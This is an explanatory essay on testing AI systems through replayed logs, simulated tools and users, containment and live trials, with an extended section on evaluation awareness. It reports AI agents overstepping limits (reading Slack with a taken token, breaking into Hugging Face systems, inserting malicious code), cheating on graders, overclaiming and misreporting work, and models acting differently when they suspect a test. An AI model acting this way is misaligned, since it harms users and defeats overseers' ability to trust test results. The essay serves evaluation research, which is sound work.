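The first ratio compares two simulations that differ only in their openings, so it measures the effect of changed inputs. The second compares reality with a simulation that has the right openings, so it measures the effect of the environment. Because the ratios multiply, the two errors can cancel. If old openings double an estimate and a poor environment halves it, the forecast will match reality despite both errors.

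The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues had generated the replies with a different pipeline from the one that serves real users, and they suspect this software difference was the main cause. They have since fixed it.

That is encouraging, because engineers can improve an environment but can't control what people type. But the finding comes from a series of similar chatbots released a few months apart. A model with a major new ability could change what people ask for, making last month's openings a poor guide to new ones. Using the most recent conversations should help, because rates also drifted within single deployments.

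Any organisation with logs can run a version of this check before it tests a new model. The hospital would replay its recorded questions to the model it already uses. If that model's simulated error rate doesn't match its recorded one, something is wrong with the environment, and the same problem would affect a forecast for the new model.

### Why rare disasters escape replay

Suppose a fault occurs with probability p in each conversation, and a test of n independent conversations finds no cases. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

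(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line holds because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*.

If the hospital tests its tool on 300 questions and finds no missed dangerous interactions, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At 400 questions a day, that would be four missed interactions daily. To show with the same confidence that the tool misses no more than one a year, the hospital would need to test it on 438,000 questions, or three years' worth, without finding a miss.

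The rule also assumes that the grader catches every case. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, use the same arithmetic in reverse to calculate that a fault with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000 replies. But a single appearance may not be enough for anyone to recognise a new kind of fault. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind only after ten cases. With about 700,000 conversations, and an allowance for up to ten unknown kinds, they could rule out new faults only above a rate of about 0.003%, nearly seven times the bound that the rule of three gives for that sample size.

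A replay of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. If the replay contained no such failure, that would show only that the rate is below three in a million, which is 30 times the true rate. A service with 10 million conversations a day would have the failure about once a day. OpenAI says its own experiments could in practice measure rates down to about one case in 200,000 messages.

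Testers can detect rarer problems by replaying more of the openings that seem likely to cause trouble, then giving those cases less weight in the total, as they do for rare types of task. Replay can't reveal a danger that arises only from a new ability, because no old conversation would trigger it. Testers still have to look for such dangers with prompts written to provoke them.

### Public conversations as a substitute

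Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share their transcripts. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the final reply in each. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would have more of a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

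That is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old. In Sheahan and Carroll's companion study of five models, WildChat openings even produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate. But some forecasts missed by much more than the averages suggest. The range that contained 95% of the WildChat forecasts extended to errors of about a factor of 11.

The forecasts were much worse for six faults that the researchers associate with agents, such as claiming to have finished a task or promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the rest. That figure can't be typical, because they also report an average of only 3.6 times for a group of eight categories that includes all six. A few very large errors probably account for the difference. The forecasts were probably worse for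 these faults because WildChat contains very little agent-like work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake. With the reasoning hidden, the average WildChat error for misaligned conduct was a factor of 3.1 rather than 2.5, a difference that could be due to chance. An outside auditor could therefore use WildChat for a rough comparison of chatbots, but not to judge a coding agent. It is also unclear how well the method would work for other companies' models, since WildChat came from ChatGPT and the researchers could check it only against OpenAI's traffic.

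### Simulating the tools

A chatbot needs only the conversation to write its next reply, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. The results of those calls depend on files, servers and accounts that have changed since the original run. Testers usually can't rebuild all of these, and they can't run an unreleased model on the live systems because it could leak the data or delete the files that the test is meant to protect.

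Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. The idea is a few years old. *CM2* (2026), a paper on training agents, credits a system called ToolEmu with showing that simulated tools can expose risky behaviour without any real infrastructure. The hard part is making the results realistic, and the OpenAI team gave the simulating model four aids:

- the original run, so that it can return the same result for the same call and reproduce failures such as a dropped connection
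- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator can run commands
- a searchable database of tool calls and results from other conversations
- read-only access to network services, to look up what a request would have returned

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. GPT-5.5 redid the final turn of runs that GPT-5.4 had carried out. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw the real and simulated versions in random order and had to pick the real one. If the simulation were perfect, the judge would choose the simulated version 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four.

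This test measures only whether a run looks real to another model. The simulator and the judge were both built on GPT-5.4, and the team spent eight rounds tuning their prompts. If the simulator left out a stray password that would have led the agent to misbehave, the run could look entirely real and still miss the misbehavior. A more reassuring result is that GPT-5.4 misbehaved at rates close to those in real use when it redid its own tasks.

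According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI has since used simulated tools to replay 54,218 internal coding tasks with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times for conduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking for permission, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

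Astra received 53% fewer serious flags. If we treat the counts as independent, the range consistent with chance alone is about 30% to 69% fewer. The finding that Astra received fewer flags is fairly secure, because both models faced the same tasks and the same simulator, so the simulator's flaws should partly cancel. The absolute rates are less certain. The judge picked the simulated Astra run as the real one 42.6% of the time, which is further from 50% than in the earlier study.

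For common apps, testers can write ordinary programs that imitate the tools. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use personal apps, checked such programs against 50 recorded interactions with the workplace app Lark, half of which had failed. Before each comparison, the researchers restored the real tool's starting state. Programs based on the real tools' observed behaviour gave responses about three times as similar to the originals as those from a simulation based on documentation alone. That simulation tended to return generic error messages. An agent often uses the exact error it receives to decide what to try next, so a vague message can lead it to take steps it would never take in real use.

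### Simulating the users

Replay ends at the point where the user would answer. To test a whole conversation, most agent benchmarks use another language model to play the user. A well-known early example is τ-bench (2024), in which an agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop. In each of its 165 tasks, the simulated customer has a goal, such as changing a flight, and the agent has tools and a set of company policies. The agent's score depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the correct state.

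In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced simulated customers with 451 people and kept the tasks and the agent the same. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers.

The transcripts suggest why. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of messages from people. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at once. People were more likely to say that they needed help with a return and wait for questions, and some got angry. An agent that has dealt only with the simulated customers has rarely had to get missing information from someone who is annoyed.

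A stronger model doesn't necessarily make a better simulated user, and prompting doesn't easily fix a poor one. The researchers rated how closely 31 simulators resembled people on a 100-point scale. The best scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. In a small trial, the researchers rewrote one simulator's prompt based on their findings. Some of its behavior became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

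The bias doesn't always favour the agent. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) sorted τ-bench's shop tasks into six levels by how often an agent succeeded with simulated customers, then had people play the customer in 18 of them. On tasks where the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Some of the first gap is probably luck, because the researchers chose those tasks for having failed five times out of five, and the agent would have succeeded at a few of them on a sixth try. Luck is a less likely explanation for the second gap.

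Averaged over all six levels, the success rate was 50% in simulation and 45.2% with American participants. These averages differ by only 4.8 points, but the typical error at each level was about 15 points, so a tester who compared only the averages might overestimate the accuracy of the simulated customers.

The average also hid differences between people. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English, and the simulated results matched the real ones less closely for the second group. The same agent's success rate also varied with the simulator. On the full set of shop tasks, it was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A nine-point gap between two agents on a leaderboard could therefore come entirely from testers using different models to simulate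 the customer.

### Replaying conversations to a simulated user

Testers can reverse deployment simulation to examine a simulated user. They cut off a real conversation after an assistant message, have the simulator write the user's next message, and compare it with what the real person wrote. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) did this with WildChat conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed one of the user's opinions.

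Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after the assistant challenged their view and 8.2% after it agreed with them. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, playing the user, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It reacted mostly to whether the assistant was right. In one conversation, the user believed that nothing falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user kept defending the idea, but the simulated user, which was supposed to believe it too, explained why it was wrong.

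After a challenge, gpt-6-luna also often replied that the assistant had misread its request, and Huang estimates that about half of these replies were disguised pushback. Counting those as pushback narrows the difference from real users but doesn't eliminate it. Other models did better. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back far too often overall, but it distinguished between challenges and endorsements about as much as people do.

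This matters most in tests of *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to give way to a user who is wrong. If the simulated user objects mainly when the assistant has made a mistake, giving way is usually the right response, and the test can't distinguish a sycophantic model from one that accepts correction.

Real users can also lose interest and leave, which a simulated customer with a fixed goal has no reason to do. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a verified payment. At several points in each conversation, a simulator wrote the customer's next message. Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. After a sales pitch, simulated customers weighed up the offer 75% of the time and real customers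 45%. A company that tuned its agent on the simulation would therefore overestimate how well pressure works.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or unresponsive. This cut its average bias to a fifth of what it had been, but the simulator was still too eager when standing in for people who later left, and it became too hesitant for people who later paid. Chen's conclusion that better prompting can't solve the problem is too strong, because even an ideal simulator would show this pattern. Its only input is the conversation so far, and the real customer may already have decided to leave without saying so. A simulator that is right on average for each transcript will therefore look too eager compared with those who left and too hesitant compared with those who paid. The first simulator did have a real fault, which was being too eager on average with both groups, and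 the new instruction seems to have removed most of it.

### Choosing and checking a simulated user

Since simulators differ so much, testers need a way to check the one they use. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, found that existing checks miss serious faults. They deliberately broke a simulator in ten ways, such as by instructing it to approve broken work or to favour one agent, and ran four published sets of checks on the results. Three sets each caught five or six faults, and the fourth caught none. None detected the favouritism, though it changed the ranking of the agents.

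The researchers' checks caught all ten faults, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the same team chose the faults. Their comparison of six simulators on 351 real sessions is more useful. The simulator whose ranking of agents came closest to the reference ranking was not the one that behaved most like people. A company choosing between two agents may therefore need a different simulator from one that wants to know how its customers will react.

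Like the system under test, a simulated user has a scaffold, and this surrounding software can affect its behavior. In a cooking simulation with 45 human participants, *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) found that simulated users resembled people in most respects but spoke to the assistant far more often. The researchers suggest this may be because the software kept asking the simulated users whether they wanted to say something.

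Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. If the agents rank in the same order with people, the simulation was good enough for choosing between them. The success rate should still be measured with people. For the hospital, a few dozen conversations with real nurses would show whether the simulated nurses leave out kidney function as often as real ones do.

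### Keeping a realistic test contained

The more real access a test gives a model, the more damage the model can do during the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI responded by tightening its own test conditions. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the new requirements for Astra and other models with strong hacking skills include isolated environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and broader monitoring. According to OpenAI, the monitoring system also alerts people who can stop a run.

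Simulated tools contain a model more strictly. The UK AI Security Institute used them to test what Astra would do in a hard cybersecurity exercise if someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. Other language models simulated every tool call, so Astra could not reach any real system. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to insert harmful code into open-source software outside the exercise. With a live connection, those actions would have targeted real software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra took malicious actions in 2 of 500 runs.

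Simulation makes the test somewhat less realistic. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. The institute couldn't tell how much this affected Astra's behavior. Partial access has its own risks, since even a read-only connection can leak data if the model puts confidential text in the address of a web page it requests.

The containment a test needs depends on what the system can change. The hospital's drug tool only writes text for clinicians, so testers can run it on copies of patient records with little danger. An agent that could also order medication would need a copy of the ordering system, and someone should confirm before the first run that the copy has no working connection to the pharmacy.

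## When a model can tell a test from real use

Astra's suspicion that its environment was a simulation is an example of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. Copying the deployment's tasks doesn't remove it. Suppose the hospital's testers take a nurse's question about potassium word for word, but attach it to a patient called Test Patient 4, whose record contains only the three facts needed for the answer. In the formula B = f(M, S, C), they have kept the weights (M) and the scaffold (S) but changed the context (C), so a model that reacts to the odd record may behave differently on the ward.

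When a test has the wrong mix of tasks, testers can reweight the results because they know each task's share of the test and of real use. To correct for a model's awareness that it is being tested, they would need to know how much that awareness changes its behaviour. They can't learn this by adding more questions that are obviously part of a test, such as questions about "Test Patient 4".

Test awareness can distort measures of usefulness as well as safety. BrowseComp tests how well models find hard-to-locate information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answer key. Customers' research tasks have no answer key to decrypt, so those successes wouldn't carry over to them.

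### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in three ways, which can give very different results for the same model. They can ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test. They can search for remarks about tests in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Or they can change what the model believes about its situation and see whether it acts differently.

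Williams and colleagues made the first two kinds of measurement on GPT-5.2, using real ChatGPT conversations, replayed ones and a range of ordinary tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and classified it as real use or a test. Monitors then searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for *metagaming*, or reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the work.

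| Source of the transcripts | Detector calls it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning contains metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly working against the developer) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
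| AIME, a maths contest | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA, private questions | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench, private coding tasks | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The detector recognised nearly every ordinary test, mostly from obvious cues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mislabelled seem to have come from users trying out the model's abilities or wanting help with school assignments.

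GPT-5.2 could identify almost every AIME run as a test, but its reasoning on AIME rarely mentioned grading or oversight. Thinking about the grader does little to help a model solve a maths problem, because the right answer is the same whoever sets it. In a test for reward hacking, where a model can score by exploiting the grader, GPT-5.2 reasoned about grading or oversight three-quarters of the time.

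The 5.38% and 5.12% figures are close, which is good evidence that replayed conversations look like ordinary traffic. This doesn't prove that a model couldn't tell them apart, because the detector judged each transcript separately instead of comparing a replayed one with a real one. The replay also used openings from GPT-5.2's own conversations, whereas a model replayed before its release might notice that the earlier replies aren't in its own style.

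A model's written reasoning is even harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) followed the company's o3 model through a stage of training aimed only at capabilities. The share of alignment test runs in which the model mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though this training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming in general also rose where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

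A fall in such remarks can be a good or bad sign. One test pushes the model strongly towards a goal and gives it an incentive to falsify a log. Between the end of that training stage and o3's release, metagaming on this test fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader.

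Other work suggests that models may recognise a test without saying so in writing. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open-weight models it surveyed almost never mentioned a test in scenarios that tempt agents to misbehave. If those models did suspect a test and act on it, a monitor reading their output would find little sign of the suspicion. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review of the subject, reports that Anthropic's model Mythos showed test-aware behaviour with no trace of that awareness in its written reasoning.

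For anyone who wants to use a test result, the effect on behaviour matters most. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the runs that it takes for tests and 10% of those that it takes for real use. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate will be

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

while the rate in real use will be close to 10%. If both rates were 5%, the same amount of awareness would do no harm.

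To estimate the two rates, researchers have to change the model's belief and keep the task the same. (Comparing runs that mention a test with runs that don't is risky, because the most artificial tasks may also be the most tempting.) They can add or remove a sentence in the prompt. They can also find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies test awareness and strengthen or weaken it while the model works, as Abdelnabi and Salem did in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*

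A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would in real use. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding it reduced such behaviour. But Abdelnabi and Salem point out that a model may also comply more readily with a harmful request if the consequences seem unreal, just as a person might agree to break a window on a film set.

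Published safety reports don't always show whether a model behaves better or worse when it recognizes a test. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine the transcripts of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge then scored how far the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The score was 6 or more out of 10 in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of this effect. The objection is fair, because without that estimate a reader knows that many of the results may be off but can't adjust any of them.

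### Lower success in tests than in production

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that models behaved worse in OpenAI's safety tests for agents than in real use. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better in a test.

These tests are long tasks in which the agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. Hsu and Arnesen compared the agents' success rate in the tests with their success rate on production decisions that depended on a comparable distinction. For instance, a test with a warning against overwriting a file would be compared with production cases in which agents met similar warnings. The *evaluation-production gap* is the difference between the two rates. If an agent handled 80% of the warnings correctly in tests and 90% in production, the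 gap would be 10 percentage points.

All six models in the study succeeded less often in the tests than in production, some substantially less often. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

The researchers then varied what they told the agents. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured had a large effect. Success rates moved in opposite directions depending on whether the agent was told the correct objective or an incorrect one. An agent that thinks a test measures persistence may treat a warning as an obstacle to get around, while one that thinks it measures caution may stop. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a similar mistake, in which a model correctly works out that it is in an alignment test but wrongly concludes that it must follow every instruction,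 including dangerous ones, to pass.

The comparison with production is weaker evidence than the experiment with stated objectives. Test designers look for tempting situations, so the test decisions may have been harder than the production decisions the researchers matched them with. Six models are also too few to establish that wrong guesses about the objective cause a larger gap. The experiment avoids both problems because only the description of the test changed. It shows that a belief about the objective can change the score, but not that such beliefs account for the whole gap.

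If they account for much of it, a developer who takes the test scores at face value will underestimate how safe its agents are. That seems better than overestimating their safety, but it could still lead to a bad choice between two models, since the one that guesses objectives better will look safer.

### One line in the prompt of Claude Fable 5.2

Eight days later, a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) seemed to contradict the finding that telling a model about a test makes little difference. It used a *honeypot*, a test that gives a model a tempting chance to misbehave, in this case by taking a shortcut to cheat. peralice ran it with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour.

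The line cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but it cut the previous version's rate (Fable 5.1) only from 57% to 53%.

peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and because such runs are expensive, the comparison covers one change to one environment. peralice also retitled the post, which had originally called Fable 5.2 "very, very paranoid", after a reader's comment made that description seem less certain. Still, a fall from 34% to 7% is large enough to take seriously as a result about that environment.

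The wording of peralice's line could explain most of the conflict with OpenAI's result. The line states that the model is in a benchmark and that the benchmark measures *behaviour*, which strongly hints that the testers are watching for the shortcut. It is therefore closer to OpenAI's correct objective, which had a large effect, than to OpenAI's bare announcement of an evaluation, which had none.

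Someone could check this easily by running the honeypot with three lines: a bare mention of a benchmark, peralice's wording, and a claim that the benchmark measures the speed of the finished code. If the objective is what matters, the first line should have little effect and the last might even increase cheating.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* supports this account with evidence from another model, Qwen3-32B. The model's reasoning sometimes treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes as a test of its boundaries. Its compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when it treated the request as a test of ability. A single score for "awareness" would not have distinguished between the two kinds of run.

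Differences between models probably matter too, since the same line had almost no effect on Fable 5.1. Hsu and Arnesen's six models can't have included Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released after they published. Fable 5.2 may be better at working out what a hint implies, or more inclined to act on it.

Both results could come from what OpenAI calls *reward-seeking*, in which a model forms an idea of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model would do well in a safety test only if it guessed the objective correctly. Telling it that it was being tested would hardly change its behavior, because it couldn't work out from that alone what to do. The evidence fits this explanation, but it also fits a more innocent one, that a clearer description of any task helps a model do what the person setting it wants.

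Fable 5.2's other results give some reason to prefer the less innocent explanation. Across all of peralice's honeypots, it cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. peralice at first suspected that the runs marked as cheating were grader errors, because the model's account of its solutions sounded fine. But the model had said its code used slightly different numbers from the ones it contained, and the difference was material. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in the grader on an ordinary coding task that nobody had designed as a trap. By peralice's estimate, it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, so a buyer who looked only at the honeypot scores would have expected a much more honest model.

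Even prompts that never mention a test can affect how much a model cheats. In a predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than by any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. For example, the model hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. METR believes the scaffold's prompts can influence the rate of cheating.

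### Making a test harder to recognise

Using real inputs is the most effective remedy that has been measured well. Replaying them reduced the share of transcripts that GPT-5.2's detector classified as tests from nearly 100% to about 5%, the same as for real traffic. A tester who has no logs, or who needs a rare situation that the logs don't contain, has to invent the input, which takes more care.

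*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. A tester could write a believable company history and staff directory, yet still reveal the test by asking the agent to do something nobody would ask of it. The paper also found that removing instructions for the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness, even in capable models. This remedy doesn't suit a deployment whose real prompt contains such instructions, because removing them would make the test's scaffold different from the deployment's.

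Tool responses have to be believable individually and consistent with each other. If one command lists 40 files in a folder and the next finds only 12, an agent has good reason to suspect a simulation. Running both commands on a copy of the real files avoids the contradiction, and OpenAI's tool simulator could do this.

A realism check can find the remaining cues that distinguish a test from real use before anyone relies on the results. The tester gives a detector model a mixture of test and real transcripts, reads the explanations for its classifications, removes the cues they identify, and repeats the process. After several rounds, the test may fool only that detector, so the final check should use a different model, preferably one at least as capable as the model under test. The tester should also include some pairs of one real and one artificial transcript, because identifying the artificial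 transcript in a pair is easier than judging a transcript alone.

A developer has an interest in finding its own tests realistic, which is a reason to let outsiders check them. In November 2026 the research organisation Transluce announced that its staff would spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

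Some researchers steer the model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested, so they don't have to remove every cue. The Qwen result points to a risk with this method. If steering weakens the model's suspicion that it is in a safety test more than its suspicion that it is in an ability test, compliance could rise for a reason unrelated to real use.

A model can also mistake a test for real use and still behave differently after deployment if the test didn't match the job it is later given. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a model that works alone to design a company's security, without suspecting that this is a test. The company then deploys it as part of a security team, where it collaborates badly.

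### Situations too dangerous to test for real

All of these remedies face an objection in the cases where failure would be worst. Testers must prevent the model from doing serious harm during a safety test, but a useful deployment often has to give it enough access to do serious harm. The model could use this difference to recognize a test, and testers can't remove the difference without creating the danger that the test is supposed to avoid.

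A hospital might test an ordering agent on a copy of its ordering system. In live use, the agent's orders would reach the pharmacy, stock levels would fall and staff would call to query the doses. The agent could find out which system it was using by placing a harmless order for saline and checking the stock the next day. A better simulation could fake the stock level too, but the agent needs only one check that the testers didn't think of. A live deployment also provides more evidence that it is real as the weeks pass.

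As a detector, GPT-5.2 mistook only about one in 10,000 scheming tests for real use and correctly identified about 95% of real conversations. A model that could detect tests equally well, and misbehaved only when it believed the situation was real, would find an opportunity to misbehave in about one in 10,000 test runs but in almost every conversation with users. There is no evidence that GPT-5.2 follows such a policy, but a clean record on those tests couldn't rule it out.

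In a comment on *A Framework for Eval Awareness*, a reader argues that the danger comes from *deployment awareness*, a model's ability to be confident that a situation is real. A model that has this ability in even one important task could behave well whenever it is unsure and wait until it is confident. A model that can only recognise some tests isn't a great danger, because it also has to behave well in the tests it doesn't recognise or get caught.

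One reply to the objection is that testers can measure how well a model distinguishes tests from real use. They can't observe the model in a dangerous deployment, so they would build two harmless environments, a pretend test and a pretend deployment, and see whether it can tell them apart. If it can't, and the pretend task is easier than the real one, it should fail at the real one too. But testers would struggle to show that the pretend task is easier. A single overlooked signal, such as every test using dates before the release, could make the real distinction trivial. A model might also fail on purpose, and one that recognized both environments as tests would have no reason to treat them differently.

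*Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) proposes making real deployments resemble safety tests, rather than the reverse, so that a model with bad intentions could never be sure that it was safe to act. This addresses deployment awareness directly, and it requires only that the model suspect it might be in a test. But OpenAI's gap study suggests a drawback. If agents handle warnings worse when they misread the purpose of a test, filling real work with signs of a test could make well-meaning agents less reliable. The proposal also can't disguise an agent's effects on the world, which are its best evidence of whether it is deployed.

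Developers could instead train models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested. Anthropic asks this of Claude in the document that sets out how the model should act. If the training worked, it would no longer matter whether a model could recognize a test. But developers could check that it had worked only by running more tests, which a model that recognized them could pass, or by observing the model in real use. According to another comment on the framework, developers would have little need for this kind of test if they could already trust a model not to act strategically.

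Limited real use provides the most convincing reply to this concern, though an incomplete one. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model for long-running tasks after several incidents, then built tests from the failures it had observed. Improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. Test results can therefore carry over to real use, at least when the tests come from real failures and someone checks the model's behaviour afterwards. A developer could extend the method by widening a model's access in small steps and comparing its predicted behaviour with its actual behaviour at each step.

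The steps have to stop before a failure could be irreversible, and a model waiting for a chance to do irreversible harm could behave well on all of them. Making the test more realistic can't fix this, but the organisation can change the deployment. If the hospital can't find out how the agent would behave with unsupervised access to the pharmacy, it can have a pharmacist approve every order so that the agent never gets that access.

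## Trials with real users and live traffic

If a pharmacist has to approve every order, the hospital can also count the refusals and use the count to decide whether to loosen supervision. Live tests like this involve the real users, workload and consequences that simulations have to imitate. They can also hurt people, so organisations usually begin with the tests that can do the least harm.

| Kind of test | What happens | What it can show | Main cost | Who bears the risk |
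|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The model answers live requests, but no user sees the answers | Errors and speed on today's inputs | Running two systems and checking where they differ | Almost nobody, if the data stay private |
| Limited release | A small group uses the system | How people react to it, and its common faults | Close supervision | The first users |
| Randomised comparison | Chance decides who gets the system | Whether the system causes better results than the alternative | Many cases, and people willing to go without | Whichever group gets the worse option |
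| Monitoring after release | Everyone uses the system while staff look for faults | Rare faults, and changes over time | Permanent staff and a way to report problems | All users, and sometimes bystanders |

### Shadow running and limited release

Shadow running is like replay, except that the questions arrive as users ask them. The hospital could send each question to both its current drug tool and a new one, show the nurse only the current tool's answer, and have pharmacists review the cases where the two disagree. The new tool would then handle current questions, live patient records and peak traffic. But nurses wouldn't see its answers, so the test couldn't show whether they would misunderstand them or trust them too much. Agents are harder to shadow than tools that only write text, because testers have to block an agent's orders. After the first blocked order, the agent is working in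 a situation that its own actions would have changed.

The hospital should also decide beforehand what to do if the new tool catches a danger that the current one misses. If pharmacists read the disagreements only once a week, a patient could take the wrong dose for days before anyone looks.

In a limited release, some people do see the answers. Suppose the new tool gives a dangerous answer to 1% of questions. By the rule of three, the hospital needs about 300 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A small release limits the harm done before anyone notices the fault. If the tool answers all of the hospital's 400 questions a day and the fault takes a week to notice, it gives 28 dangerous answers. If it answers only 5% of them, it gives one or two in that week, but the hospital has to wait 15 days to reach 300 questions.

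The choice of first users also matters because volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, who may write better questions and forgive more mistakes than others on the ward.

### What random assignment adds

If errors fall after the hospital introduces a tool, the tool may be the reason, but so may a new pharmacist or a quiet month. Random assignment makes these other influences equally likely to fall on either group, so any remaining difference comes from the tool or from chance. A trial can reduce the role of chance by including more cases. The usual approximation for the number needed in each group is

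n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates in the two groups. The constant 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the conventional 5% significance level.

The hospital needs about 2,300 questions in each group, or 12 days of traffic, to detect a fall in errors from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% takes about 23,500 in each group, or nearly four months of traffic. Randomised trials therefore work well for measuring common outcomes but poorly for rare disasters.

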